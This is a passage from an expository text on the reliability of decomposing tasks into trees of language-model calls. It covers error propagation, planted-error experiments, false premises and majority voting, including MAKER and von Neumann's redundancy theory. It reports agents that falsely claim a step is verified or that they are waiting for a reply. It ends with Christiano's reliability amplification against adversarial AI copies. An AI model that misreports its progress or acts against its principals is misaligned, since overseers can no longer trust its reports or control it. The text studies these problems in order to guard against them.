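Splitting was a weak point in 2022. In *Is a Question Decomposition Unit All We Need?*, Patel, Mishra and colleagues (2022) wrote splits by hand for 50 questions from each of eight datasets. These splits corrected more than 60% of the errors that models had made on the original questions. Most of the remaining failures started with one wrong subanswer that carried through to the end. When GPT-3 wrote the splits, they were often incoherent or ended with the wrong arithmetic operation. The handwritten splits also passed arithmetic to a calculator, which replaced some of the merges, so the 60% doesn't measure the effect of splitting alone.

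*SciTaRC* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific tables, comes closer to a clean substitution. It compares how well a model answers questions with its own plans and with plans written by annotators. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B got 23.2% of questions right with its own plans and 27.5% with the annotators' plans. *SciTaRC* counts a failure as a planning failure if the model answers correctly with the annotator's plan, and as an execution failure if it doesn't. By this count, planning failures made up about 12% of all questions and execution failures over 65%.

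With the annotators' plans, the model corrected its answers to 12% of the questions, but accuracy rose by only 4.3 points, so it must also have got about 8% wrong that it had previously got right. Some of the corrections were therefore probably luck, and 12% may be too high an estimate of planning failures. It may also be too low, because a question with both a bad plan and bad execution stays wrong when only the plan changes, and is counted as an execution failure. Qwen3-80B, the largest general-purpose model in the comparison, gained nothing from good plans. It got 49.1% of questions right with them and 49.3% when it answered directly.

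*LLM-BabyBench* (2025) makes the opposite substitution. Models split missions into subgoals in a simulated world of rooms and doors, and a reliable solver carries them out, so failures come mainly from the split. On the 19 missions for which the solver itself needs ten or more subgoals, all seven models scored zero on precision. For one mission that needed 20 subgoals, including five door openings, a model listed six subgoals and opened no doors.

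Leaving out a subgoal is not always careless, though. On 143 of 320 missions, the solver's own first plan needed extra subgoals during the run. Some subquestions become apparent only after earlier ones are answered, so a tree whose whole split is fixed in advance will miss them.

To study leaves and merges, a researcher can remove split errors in advance. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) uses manually verified splits in its main experiments for this reason. It also separately checks 120 splits written by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and concludes that models of that size depend less on human-made splits than the main experiments might suggest.

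*SciTaRC* and *LLM-BabyBench* can both be right, because a table question may need a short plan and a lot of careful calculation, while a long mission needs many subgoals that are each easy to carry out. A builder can expect split faults to matter more in tasks like the long mission.

### Classifying every node

Substitution finds the part whose repair corrects the root answer. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) classified every intermediate value in a model's written working to see how errors spread. They represented tasks such as long multiplication as graphs in which each node is a value calculated from earlier ones. For each node, they checked whether the value was right and whether it followed from the inputs the model had actually used. The examples below come from the counting tree with a true total of 11.

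| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | The node and everything it depends on are right | A count of 3 for the first nine reports |
| Local error | Right inputs, wrong calculation | A yes for report 14 |
| Propagated error | A wrong input, right calculation | 3 + 5 + 4 = 12 |
| Restored | Right value, wrong calculation | 3 + 5 + 4 = 11 |

Taken literally, these definitions leave out a node with a wrong input, a wrong calculation and a wrong value, such as 3 + 5 + 4 = 13. They also count a masked error as propagated, because the merge that absorbs the false yes in the "any?" tree has a wrong input and a right calculation. A builder can avoid both problems by recording separately whether each node's inputs, calculation and value are right.

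Dziri and colleagues applied the method to GPT-4, given a few worked examples, and to a version of GPT-3 trained on step-by-step solutions. Nearly all nodes close to the inputs were fully correct, but that share fell steeply toward zero in later layers. Propagated errors usually outnumbered local ones. Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models could carry out single steps but could not plan and combine them.

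The counts alone don't support the second half of that conclusion. The single false yes for report 14 led to three propagated errors even though every merge was correct. A model that always combined steps correctly but occasionally got a single step wrong would also show more propagated errors than local ones, and fewer fully correct nodes in each later layer.

Restored values were common in logic puzzles and in a task that involved choosing numbers from a list. In multiplications of four-digit by two-digit numbers, 82.3% of the correct final answers had at least one error in the working. Dziri and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had memorized answers. If so, the written working did not produce the answer, and correcting a line of it might not change the answer. This is less of a problem in a tree of separate calls, where a merge that sees only the subanswers has little else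 to base its answer on.

Dziri and colleagues also prove that accuracy in a long chain cannot settle above *c*/(*c* + *ε*), where *ε* is the chance that a step introduces an error and *c* is the highest chance that a step turns a wrong value back into the right one. The same formula gave 91% for a model that often corrects its own mistakes. But Dziri and colleagues assume that *c* is much smaller than *ε*, because a wrong value would become right only by coincidence. If *ε* is 1% and *c* is 0.1%, the limit is 9%.

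Later reasoning models put that assumption in doubt, because they can return to an earlier step and correct it. The long sums that R1 managed in the experiments by Sinha and colleagues are hard to reconcile with a limit near 9%, though they don't show how much of the improvement came from repairs. Measuring that would require the same node-by-node classification of R1's working. Because a reasoning model may write a wrong value and replace it later, the classification would also have to record both the first value and the one the model finally used.

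## Why wrong intermediate answers are accepted as premises

The false yes for report 14 spread because every merge above it correctly added the subanswers it was given. A merge usually receives subanswers as facts, with instructions to combine them and not to decide whether they are right. To find the mistake, whoever does the merge would need both a reason to doubt the count of 5 and access to the text of report 14, and the tree supplies neither.

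Builders often isolate nodes to hide each node's mistakes and false starts from the others, even though this makes wrong subanswers harder to catch. Whether isolation is worthwhile depends on how much harm visible mistakes do and how often models and people notice a mistake when they can see the evidence.

### A running sum with planted mistakes

Sinha and colleagues measured the harm with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the researchers name a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and replies with only the new total. Models almost never failed when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them, but they failed much more often when they had to do both and keep a running total. Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first test, had less than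 a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake, which implies an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn.

A turn counted as correct if the model changed the previous total by the right amount, even if that total was already wrong. This measure ignores propagated errors, so it should have stayed level if the model was equally likely to make a mistake on every turn, but it fell as the run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Smaller models did worse on turn 100 than on turn 1 even with a perfect history, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. But accuracy on turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong totals rose.

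The paper calls this self-conditioning. It proposes that this happens because models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes includes another mistake. Larger models were no less affected. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect on turn 100 when the history was correct, but errors planted in the history still lowered their accuracy.

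Self-conditioning does more damage in trees whose root can tolerate a few errors than in all-must-hold trees, where the first mistake already makes the root answer wrong. Suppose one model reads all 27 trial reports in a single conversation, with an error rate of 1% per report that jumps to 10% after its first mistake. The jump doesn't change the 76% chance of a perfect run, but it raises the average number of mistakes in an imperfect run from 1.1 to 2.4.

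Hiding the older turns from the model improved its accuracy. This works for a running sum because the latest total contains everything needed for the next turn. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals worked less well. Gemma3 models improved at first but then ran out of context, while Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the recheck.

The Qwen3 reasoning models' accuracy on turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier total was wrong. Writing out the steps can't fully explain this, since Gemma3 models that did so still got worse as the planted errors increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the Qwen3 models to give right answers rather than likely continuations, and that the software may help by deleting their reasoning from earlier turns. They also noticed that the models' reasoning did not refer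 back to earlier totals.

If so, the models may have added up the words again from the start, since all of them were still in the conversation. The wrong premise would then have had no effect because the models never used it, not because they recognized it as wrong. A merge that receives only subanswers can't start over this way, because it doesn't have the reports.

### Snowballing in 2023 and since

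Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied how one false statement can lead a model into others. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a number is prime. The models nearly always gave the answer first and justified it afterwards. GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which it does not. In a new conversation, it correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677. When asked separately about the false claims in their own justifications, ChatGPT recognized 67% of them as false and GPT-4 recognized 87%. In the paper's examples, the right answer to the follow-up question is always no, so a general tendency to say no would inflate these figures.

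This supports isolation, because the model had no earlier answer to defend in the new conversation. But the follow-up question also contained everything the model needed. Checking whether the trial in report 14 had a placebo group, by contrast, requires access to report 14.

Even then, reasoning before answering removed all errors on one set of questions and cut the error rate to 10% or less on the prime number questions and 30% or less on the third set. But when GPT-4 still got an answer wrong, it had nearly always made a false claim that it could recognize as false when shown the claim separately.

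Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for the same effect in long factual answers by Qwen3 models. A claim was more likely to lack support after an unsupported claim than after a supported one, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in a model with 8 billion parameters. These ratios don't support Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable. After a supported claim, the next one lacked support 74% of the time in the smallest model and 29% in the larger one. The smallest model's ratio therefore couldn't exceed 1.35. After an unsupported claim, the figures imply rates of about 80% and 50%, so the larger model did better in both cases.

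Errors seem to cluster more in the larger model, relative to how often it errs. Difficult topics could explain part of this, but the effect remained when Chakrabarti looked only at answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims. The later false claims were also harder to detect. One common warning sign is variation in meaning when a model answers the same question repeatedly, and this variation was about 30% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a series.

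### Wrong drafts in plain view

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning models that see a wrong answer do better when told to check it. They took competition problems that good open models solved only some of the time, and showed each model one or two wrong solutions by those open models. The model had to verify each draft before writing its own solution. The table averages their results over four equally weighted problem sets with 60 problems in total.

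| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% | 83% |
| Nemotron-32B | 76% | 62% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% | 45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% | 21% |

The two strongest models lost very little, but the drafts came from weaker models, and the strong models might find their own mistakes harder to spot. I would also treat the Gemini 3 Pro figures with some caution because six of its twelve scores match Gemini 2.5 Pro's exactly, which may be a copying error.

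The open models' accuracy still fell on most tasks when the prompt said that the draft was incorrect and warned against copying it. On one problem set, GPT-OSS-20B got 28.5% right in the runs where it had itself concluded that the draft was wrong, compared with 51.9% without a draft. The comparison is rough because those runs cover a different mix of problems. In a puzzle where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression equal to 24, the models' new expressions were also closer in structure to the wrong draft than their attempts without a draft were.

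A warning can even make very small models more likely to repeat an error. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six models, all with under 2 billion parameters, and reports that seeing a software command that had just failed made all six more likely to repeat it, and that marking the command as failed increased the chance slightly further.

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted wrong answers in conversations without warning the models. On 43 problems about shapes, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by an average of 39% when the user suggested a wrong answer, and by 37% when the wrong answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply. Small open models also did worse the more often the mistake appeared in the conversation. After five repetitions, between 65% and 94% of their wrong answers to a set of difficult science questions were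 the planted one. Each question had three wrong options, so about a third would match it by chance.

These experiments plant a wrong answer to the same question the model has to answer. They therefore apply most directly to a node that can see failed attempts at its own question, and less directly to a merge that receives a wrong answer to a subquestion. The case for hiding failed attempts from such a node is fairly good. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), showing small coding models their own failed program lowered their success rate by 6.1 points compared with a fresh attempt. Lengthening the prompt by a similar amount with correct solutions to other tasks had no effect. The largest model, which had 7 billion parameters, did no worse when it saw its failed program.

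A model that merges subanswers may not use the reasoning passed up with them. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gave the small model Qwen2.5-3B a chain of reasoning for each of 150 common-sense questions. The model's accuracy was 82% with intact chains and 29% when the last step, which states the answer, was wrong. Corrupting the second-to-last step made no difference. The model apparently copied the stated answer without using the argument for it.

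### Questions with a false premise

A wrong subanswer can also reach the next node as an unstated assumption in its question. If a reader wrongly reports that trial 14 had a placebo group, the next subquestion may be how many patients were in that group. That question can't be answered as asked unless the group existed.

Wording like this may be especially likely to make a model accept an error. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) presented false statements to Minerva-7B in several ways, always with the same question and the same request to correct mistakes. When a question about something else assumed the falsehood, such as one asking for the population of "London, capital of France", the model left it uncorrected in 18 of 25 cases, compared with 3 of 25 when the prompt stated the falsehood openly and then asked for the truth. The contrast is large, though it comes from one small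 model, and it suggests that a subquestion should present an earlier answer as a claim ("an earlier reader reported a placebo group; check this first") instead of building it into the wording.

Models vary widely in how often they challenge a false premise. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on users' own devices with 110 questions about things such as nonexistent entities. The model invented answers to 69% of them, while a Gemma model did so for about 26% and a Llama model of similar size for 13%. The first model declined to answer only 0.7% of ordinary questions, so general caution does not explain the difference.

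*MultiHoax* (2025) notes that recent models easily handle simple questions with false premises, so it uses questions that take several steps of reasoning. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) found that most of the 15 models it tested depended on explicit instructions to look for errors, and that models that reasoned well were not reliably better at finding them. *BrokenMath* (2025) asks models to prove subtly false theorems, and found that they were more likely to accept the false version of a theorem when they struggled to prove the true one.

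The most recent results are better. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 mechanics problems and made an impossible version of each by changing a value or an assumption. Models could reply that they could not solve a problem, but were not told that any were flawed. Three recent models failed to reject the impossible version in 12 of 90 replies (13%).

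If each merge in the counting tree independently missed only 13% of wrong inputs, about 0.2% of wrong leaves would get past all three merges to the root. Real merges can't come close to this. A model could find the contradictions in the mechanics problems by working through them, but nothing in a merge's input contradicts a wrong count of 5.

Asking models to be more suspicious can also make them worse at solving valid problems. Yang and Wang later retested four models from one provider, letting them call a problem flawed and asking them to explain the defect. Three models rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, but three also solved fewer of the valid ones. In a tree where most subanswers are right, a small rise in false alarms can outweigh a large rise in detected errors. If 2% of the inputs to a merge are wrong, catching half of them prevents an error in 1% of cases, so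 asking for more suspicion does more harm than good if it makes the merge fail on more than about 1% of correct inputs.

### Unused evidence in 95 failed runs

A system sometimes accepts a wrong premise even when evidence against it is available. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. It spent the remaining 81 turns assuming that it had asked Alex and reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

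They then examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several models divide up a task and exchange messages. A separate instance of the language model Claude read each run from start to finish and annotated it. The paper reports no check of agreement with human annotators, but people had previously marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs. Claude placed the origin of the fault within one step of that mark in 59% of these runs, and where the two differed, Claude's choice was usually earlier.

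In those 88 runs, the median fault entered 18% of the way through, or around step 9 of a 50-step run. The most common faults were wrong decisions made with adequate information (42% of all 95 runs) and invented facts or results (26%). In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), the evidence had reached an agent, but no agent acted on it. Agents never mentioned it in 41 runs, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. For example, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

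These figures don't show how often agents ignore contradicting evidence in general, because the sample contains only failed runs. If an agent notices an error and fully corrects it, the run may succeed and so be left out of the sample. This selection also weakens the finding that none of the 34 responses to problems fully removed the error. Under the annotation rules, the recorded fault is the earliest one whose consequences reached the final failure, so a fully repaired fault would hardly ever qualify.

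Hindsight may also have made the contradictions look clearer, since Claude knew when reading each run that the run had failed. In 16 of the runs, a content filter stopped the coordinating model and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written, so the agents had no further chance to use the evidence.

Even with these reservations, the study shows that giving nodes access to the evidence is not enough. In at least some runs, the agents had this access, which isolated merges lack, and still kept the wrong premise. Some systems also detected that they were going in circles and made a new plan, but the new plan kept the belief that had caused the loop.

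### People given wrong inputs

People also accept wrong inputs. Ought's judges tended to believe what they read. On items that Gemini got wrong, the panels that Shi and colleagues studied did much worse with Gemini's subtasks than without them. If the aided and unaided panels were comparable, the aided panels lost about four in ten of the correct answers they would otherwise have given. Poorly chosen subtasks may account for some of the loss, because Gemini wrote the subtasks as well as many of the answers to them.

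Cheng and colleagues compare the influence of a wrong draft to anchoring in people, a bias that Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974. Information can still influence people's decisions after it has been explicitly discredited. If the same holds for someone merging subanswers, a note that a count is doubtful will help less than withholding the count until someone has checked it. But this is an analogy, since Cheng and colleagues tested only models.

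Self-conditioning may be one way models differ from people. Sinha and colleagues note that people usually get better at a repetitive task with practice, whereas the models got worse. But they didn't give people the running-sum task, and a person adding numbers for 100 turns could also get tired and do worse.

### How far reasoning models have solved the problem

Reasoning protected models more in some experiments than in others. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected by planted errors in the running sum, but Qwen3-32B, also reasoning, lost 16 points on the competition problems when it was shown a single wrong draft. The most likely explanation is that the model could easily redo the sum but solved only about half of the competition problems unaided. *BrokenMath* supports this explanation, since models accepted false theorems more often when the true ones were too hard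 for them. However, Nam and colleagues found that a model's success on a problem without a planted error was only weakly related to its success with one.

GPT-5's small losses show that the effect can be minor when a strong model can see the whole problem. The evidence from long agent runs is less reassuring. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures, respectively, resembled self-conditioning. They identified these cases by looking for descriptions of repeated mistakes, so some of the agents may have been stuck on a task they couldn't do. The TRAVERSE experiments, which belong with the evidence on checking, found an error rate 11 to 14 times higher after a wrong step.

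Better reasoning also can't replace missing evidence, which is another reason to have each leaf pass up the sentence its answer is based on. Even the merge at the root would have only 12 such sentences to check. The check would catch false yeses much more easily than false noes, because a reader who overlooks a placebo group has no sentence to quote.

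## Repeating each step and taking a vote

A merge that receives a count of 5 for reports 10 to 18 has nothing to compare it with. Running the count in three separate calls provides a comparison without giving the merge the reports. If two calls return 4 and one returns 5, the tree passes up 4. The theory of this kind of redundancy dates to the early 1950s, when mathematicians asked how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts.

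### Three answers to every question

Suppose each reading of report 14 is wrong with probability *e*, and errors in three readings are independent. A majority vote fails if exactly two readings are wrong, which has probability 3*e*²(1 − *e*), or if all three are wrong, which has probability *e*³. The vote therefore fails with probability 3*e*² − 2*e*³.

| Error of one answer | Majority of three | Majority of five |
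|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.030% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.86% |
| 30% | 22% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% |

Voting reduces errors most, proportionally, when they are already rare. Taking the majority of three votes cuts a 1% error rate more than thirtyfold, but a 30% error rate by only about a quarter. When an answer is wrong more than half the time, voting raises the error rate, and five votes raise it more than three.

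In the counting tree, a three-way vote on each of the 53 operations lowers the error per operation from 1% to 0.03% and raises the reliability of the root from 59% to 98%. This takes 159 operations instead of 53. If software does the splits and merges, only the 27 readings need repeating, and voting with 81 readings raises the root's reliability from 76% to 99%. The depth-five tree is right 0.8% of the time without voting, 87% with three votes per operation, and 99.5% with five.

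These figures assume that the answers go wrong independently, which fails when all the readers make the same mistake. They also assume that nobody miscounts the votes.

### Voting on operations or on whole trees

The reviewer could use the same 159 operations to run three complete trees. This is easier to set up, because she only has to compare the three totals, but it works much less well.

| Tree | No vote | Three whole trees | Three votes per operation |
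|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 3 (53 operations) | 59% | 63% | 98% |
| Depth 5 (485 operations) | 0.8% | 0.02% | 87% |

The third column gives the chance that at least two of the three trees are free of mistakes. One mistake spoils a whole tree, so two trees fail if a reader in one misreads report 14 and a reader in the other misreads report 22. Voting on each operation corrects both mistakes, because the other two readings of each report outvote the wrong one. An operation fails only if at least two of its three answers are wrong.

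At depth five, voting on whole trees is worse than not voting, because only about one tree in 130 is free of mistakes. The reviewer would need hundreds of trees before the correct total turned up even a few times. More trees could help at depth three, where the correct total can win with less than half of the votes because the wrong trees don't all produce the same total.

### When the vote itself can go wrong

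In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann studied machines in which every component sometimes fails, including the ones that take the votes. His components are gates with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. Each gate independently gives the wrong output with probability *ε*.

If the three inputs to a majority gate are each wrong with probability *η*, its output is wrong with probability

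*ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*η*² − 2*η*³).

The vote has to be considerably more reliable than the answers it compares. If whoever takes the vote errs 1% of the time, as each reading does, the voted answer is wrong 1.03% of the time, slightly more often than a single reading. The root of the counting tree is then right 58% of the time instead of 59%, for more than three times the work. If the voter errs only 0.1% of the time, the root is right 93% of the time.

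Von Neumann had no reliable voter, so he designed a circuit that never depends on a single vote. To protect one gate, the circuit uses three complete copies of everything that feeds into it. For each of the gate's inputs, a majority gate compares the three copies and passes on the result. To protect the next gate up, the circuit uses three copies of that entire arrangement, including the votes. A failed vote therefore spoils only one copy out of three, and the next round of votes can correct it.

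The votes reduce the error on each input, but the working gate combines the remaining errors of three inputs and adds its own. The votes can offset this buildup if *ε* is below 0.73%. The output's error then settles at roughly 4*ε*, however deep the network is. With an *ε* of 0.1%, the output is right more than 99.5% of the time, while a plain chain of 485 such gates would work only 62% of the time. The 1% in the running example is too high for this construction.

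Each additional level of depth triples the number of components, though, so a chain of seven operations, the length of a path through the counting tree, would need about 3⁷, or roughly 2,200. Von Neumann called the procedure impractical. A tree with a reliable voter avoids this growth because software can copy a winning answer to wherever the tree needs it, so taking three votes per operation only triples the total.

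### The limit at one gate in six

The 0.73% comes from this construction, but a more fundamental limit appears when the inputs to a majority gate are barely better than coin flips. A perfect vote among three of them multiplies their small advantage over chance by 1.5, and the gate's own noise multiplies it by 1 − 2*ε*. The advantage survives many levels only if 1.5 × (1 − 2*ε*) is greater than 1, which requires an *ε* below 1/6, or about 16.7%. If *ε* is 1/6 or higher, every vote moves the answer closer to a coin flip.

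Von Neumann showed that his own method fails at this point, which left open whether another design could do better. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, credit Hajek and Weller with answering this question in 1991 for formulas, which are networks in which each gate's output feeds only one other gate. A formula has the same shape as a decomposition tree. With three-input gates, formulas can compute every yes-or-no function reliably if the noise is below 1/6, but not if it is 1/6 or more. Evans and Schulman extended this result to gates with any odd number of inputs. With five inputs, the exact limit is 7/30, or about 23%.

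In this theorem, "reliable" means only that the final output is more likely to be right than wrong by some fixed margin, however large the network. When the gates' error rate is just below 1/6, that margin can be tiny. The final output also comes from a single gate, so its error rate can't be lower than that gate's.

Neither limit carries over directly to a tree of language model calls. Ordinary software can count the votes with almost no errors, so a majority vote can still be reliable when individual answers are wrong 30% or 40% of the time. Something like the last-gate limit still applies if a single model call writes the final answer. The root is then at least as unreliable as that call, no matter how many votes are counted lower in the tree.

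Von Neumann avoided relying on a single last gate by changing what counts as an output. Each message travels on a bundle of many lines, and the bundle counts as a yes if, say, at least 90% of its lines carry a yes. No single gate can then spoil the result, and with enough lines the chance of failure becomes as small as the builder likes. Ordinary gates can increase the share of wrong lines, because an output bundle can inherit the wrong lines of two inputs. A second kind of component therefore has to reduce that share. It shuffles the lines, groups them in threes and takes a majority of each group, which reduces a share of 21% wrong lines to about 12%.

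In *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*, Leverentz and Thomas (2018) compare the blurring to a signal that weakens along a wire and needs regular boosting. In their example, which uses very large bundles and gates that fail 0.5% of the time, clear inputs never lead to an unclear output if the sharpening step is included.

The equivalent in a decomposition tree would be to give each merge step the full tally for each subquestion (for example, 18 votes for a count of 4 and two for a count of 5) instead of only the winning answer. The last tally must still be converted into an answer, but software can do that easily.

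### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes the system MAKER, the largest demonstration of voting on single steps. Its task is Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. The task is a single long chain instead of a branching tree, and every move has to be right.

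MAKER makes a separate call to a language model for each move. The call contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model must return one move and the resulting position. Software discards any reply that is too long or doesn't follow the required format, and repeats the call. It counts the remaining replies as votes and keeps repeating the call until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. The winning move and position go into the next call, which receives no other history.

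The chance that the right reply wins follows from a symmetry. Suppose a reply is right with probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right reply *k* ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and the reverse. The new sequence ends with the wrong reply *k* ahead. Since the original has exactly *k* more right votes than wrong ones, it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. This is true of every such pair, so the right reply wins with probability

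1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ),

and a chain of *s* steps is free of errors with that probability raised to the power *s*.

| Required lead (*k*) | Error per step, if 1% of replies are wrong | Longest chain at 95% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5 |
| 2 | 0.010% | 502 |
| 3 | 0.00010% | about 49,800 |
| 4 | 0.0000010% | about 4.9 million |

Raising the required lead *k* by one vote allows a chain about 99 times as long. So *k* grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps *s*, and the total number of calls grows as *s* × ln *s*.

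Requiring a lead of two votes is also slightly better than taking a plain majority of three. At 1% error per call, it reduces the error per operation from 0.030% to 0.010%, because a third vote is not enough to settle a one-to-one split. It takes 2.04 calls per operation on average, compared with 2.02 for a majority vote that stops as soon as two answers agree. With this rule, the counting tree would be right 99.5% of the time.

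*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies a family of chains in which a wrong choice leaves no later sign of the error. It proves that any method that only resamples the current step, without being told whether a choice was right, needs a number of calls per step that grows with the logarithm of the chain's length. Better sampling therefore can't remove the logarithm for these chains, but a perfect check on every step would, which is one argument for using checkers instead of votes.

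The formulas in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* also cover voting on pieces of several steps. For the same *k*, pieces of *m* steps need 1/*p*ᵐ⁻¹ times as many calls per step as single steps, because two runs seldom match when each contains many chances of error. At a 1% error rate per step, that is about 1.7 times as many calls for pieces of 53 steps and about 130 times as many for pieces of 485. For a small tree, a builder who can keep sampling until a winner emerges therefore loses little by voting on complete runs, as long as she compares all the intermediate answers and not just the total.

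For the full run, the researchers used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering. The reasoning model o3-mini made fewer mistakes per move, but they estimated that it would cost far more overall. Short replies from gpt-4.1-mini were wrong on about one move in 1,000. At that rate, the formula gives a 35% chance of completing the puzzle with a lead of two and a 99.9% chance with a lead of three. The researchers set *k* to 3 and cut replies off at 750 tokens, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

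A single perfect run is weak evidence for the 99.9% figure. Making no wrong decisions in about a million is compatible with a true error rate of up to three in a million, and at that rate only about one run in 20 would succeed. The number of undecided moves is better evidence, because it fell exponentially after the first three rounds of voting, as the theory predicts when errors are mostly independent.

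### Two wrong votes on the same move

The errors were not completely independent. If every move had been equally error-prone, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves in the whole run. The researchers found many more such moves when they allowed replies of up to 2,048 tokens, especially if they also used software to repair badly formatted answers.

Discarding the suspicious replies reduced the number of collisions. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. In one example, the model misread the position early on, found three legal moves where the strategy should have left one, and repeated its reasoning until it reached the limit. Such replies were too rare to change the average error rate much, but they clustered on the same moves, and voting is most vulnerable to clustered errors. A repaired answer may look like any other vote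 even though the reasoning behind it is wrong.

Move 10,241 needed 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other. The prompt showed each peg as a list with the top disk at the end. The correct move was to take disk 2 from the end of its list and place it on disk 13. In the wrong replies, the model treated the start of that list, disk 14, as the top and moved disk 13 onto that peg. This was illegal because disk 2 was on top.

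Two wrong replies competed with the right one, and both contained the same wrong move. They differed only in the position they reported, with disk 13 at the start of the list in one and at the end in the other. MAKER compares move and position together, so the wrong votes split between two candidates. If it had compared only moves, those votes would have counted together and the result would have been closer. Asking for more detail than the next step needs can therefore help a vote, because people or models that make the same mistake may still disagree about its consequences.

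The right reply's lead kept growing as the researchers drew more samples. But on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, *LEAD* (2026) reports steps where the samples converged on the same wrong move, so more votes didn't help.

### What the model did not have to work out

Three features of the task made the result possible. First, the prompt contained the strategy, so the model never had to decide how to divide the problem. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Second, to apply the strategy, each call needs only the previous move and the position of the 20 disks, which fits into three short lists. Third, each step has one right answer in a fixed format, so a program can check whether two replies match.

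The researchers could also measure the error rate before the run, since they knew the correct answer to every step. They acknowledge that a short program solves the puzzle, and say they wanted to test whether models can carry out instructions, separately from whether they can plan. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) presents MAKER as an example of the design its theory recommends, but calls the match only structural. The theory assumes that checks are never wrong when they give a verdict, whereas MAKER relies on repeated random draws.

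Answers at the leaves of the counting tree are also easy to match, because one "yes" is the same as another, but splits of open-ended questions can't be matched this way. For example, three people asked to break down "Does this drug work?" could produce three good lists of subquestions with no item in common.

One remedy is to let a model decide which answers mean the same thing. A prompt in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) instructs a model to group equivalent answers, count each group and return the answer from the largest. The vote itself can then fail, and von Neumann's formula gives a rough idea of the effect. If the grouping fails 1% of the time, voting still reduces a 10% error rate to 3.7%, but it can't improve on answers that are wrong only 1% of the time.

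### Reliability amplification

Iterated amplification needs a way to reduce errors, because each round of training builds on a team's combined answers, and combining them multiplies the error rate. In 2016, Paul Christiano proposed a procedure for this called reliability amplification. He was more concerned with an AI agent that occasionally acts against the people it works for than with arithmetic mistakes. In his model, a copy of the agent is adversarial with probability *ε* and otherwise trustworthy.

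The procedure lets three copies talk for a while, and then each proposes an action. All three vote for every proposal they approve of, and the procedure picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If all three copies are trustworthy, the result is fine. If two or more are adversarial, the result is probably bad, but this happens with a probability of only about 3*ε*². The outcome therefore depends mainly on the case of one adversarial copy, which has a probability of about 3*ε*. In that case, choosing a proposal blindly would pick the bad one a third of the time, which leaves the error at about *ε*, the same as without voting, so any ability to recognize good proposals reduces the error below that.

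Applied to the counting tree with an *ε* of 1%, the procedure would give the following results:

| Chance that one bad proposal wins against two good ones | Error per operation | Root right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 (blind choice) | 1.0% | 58% |
| 10% | 0.32% | 84% |
| 1% | 0.06% | 97% |
| 0 (the good copies always agree) | 0.03% | 98% |

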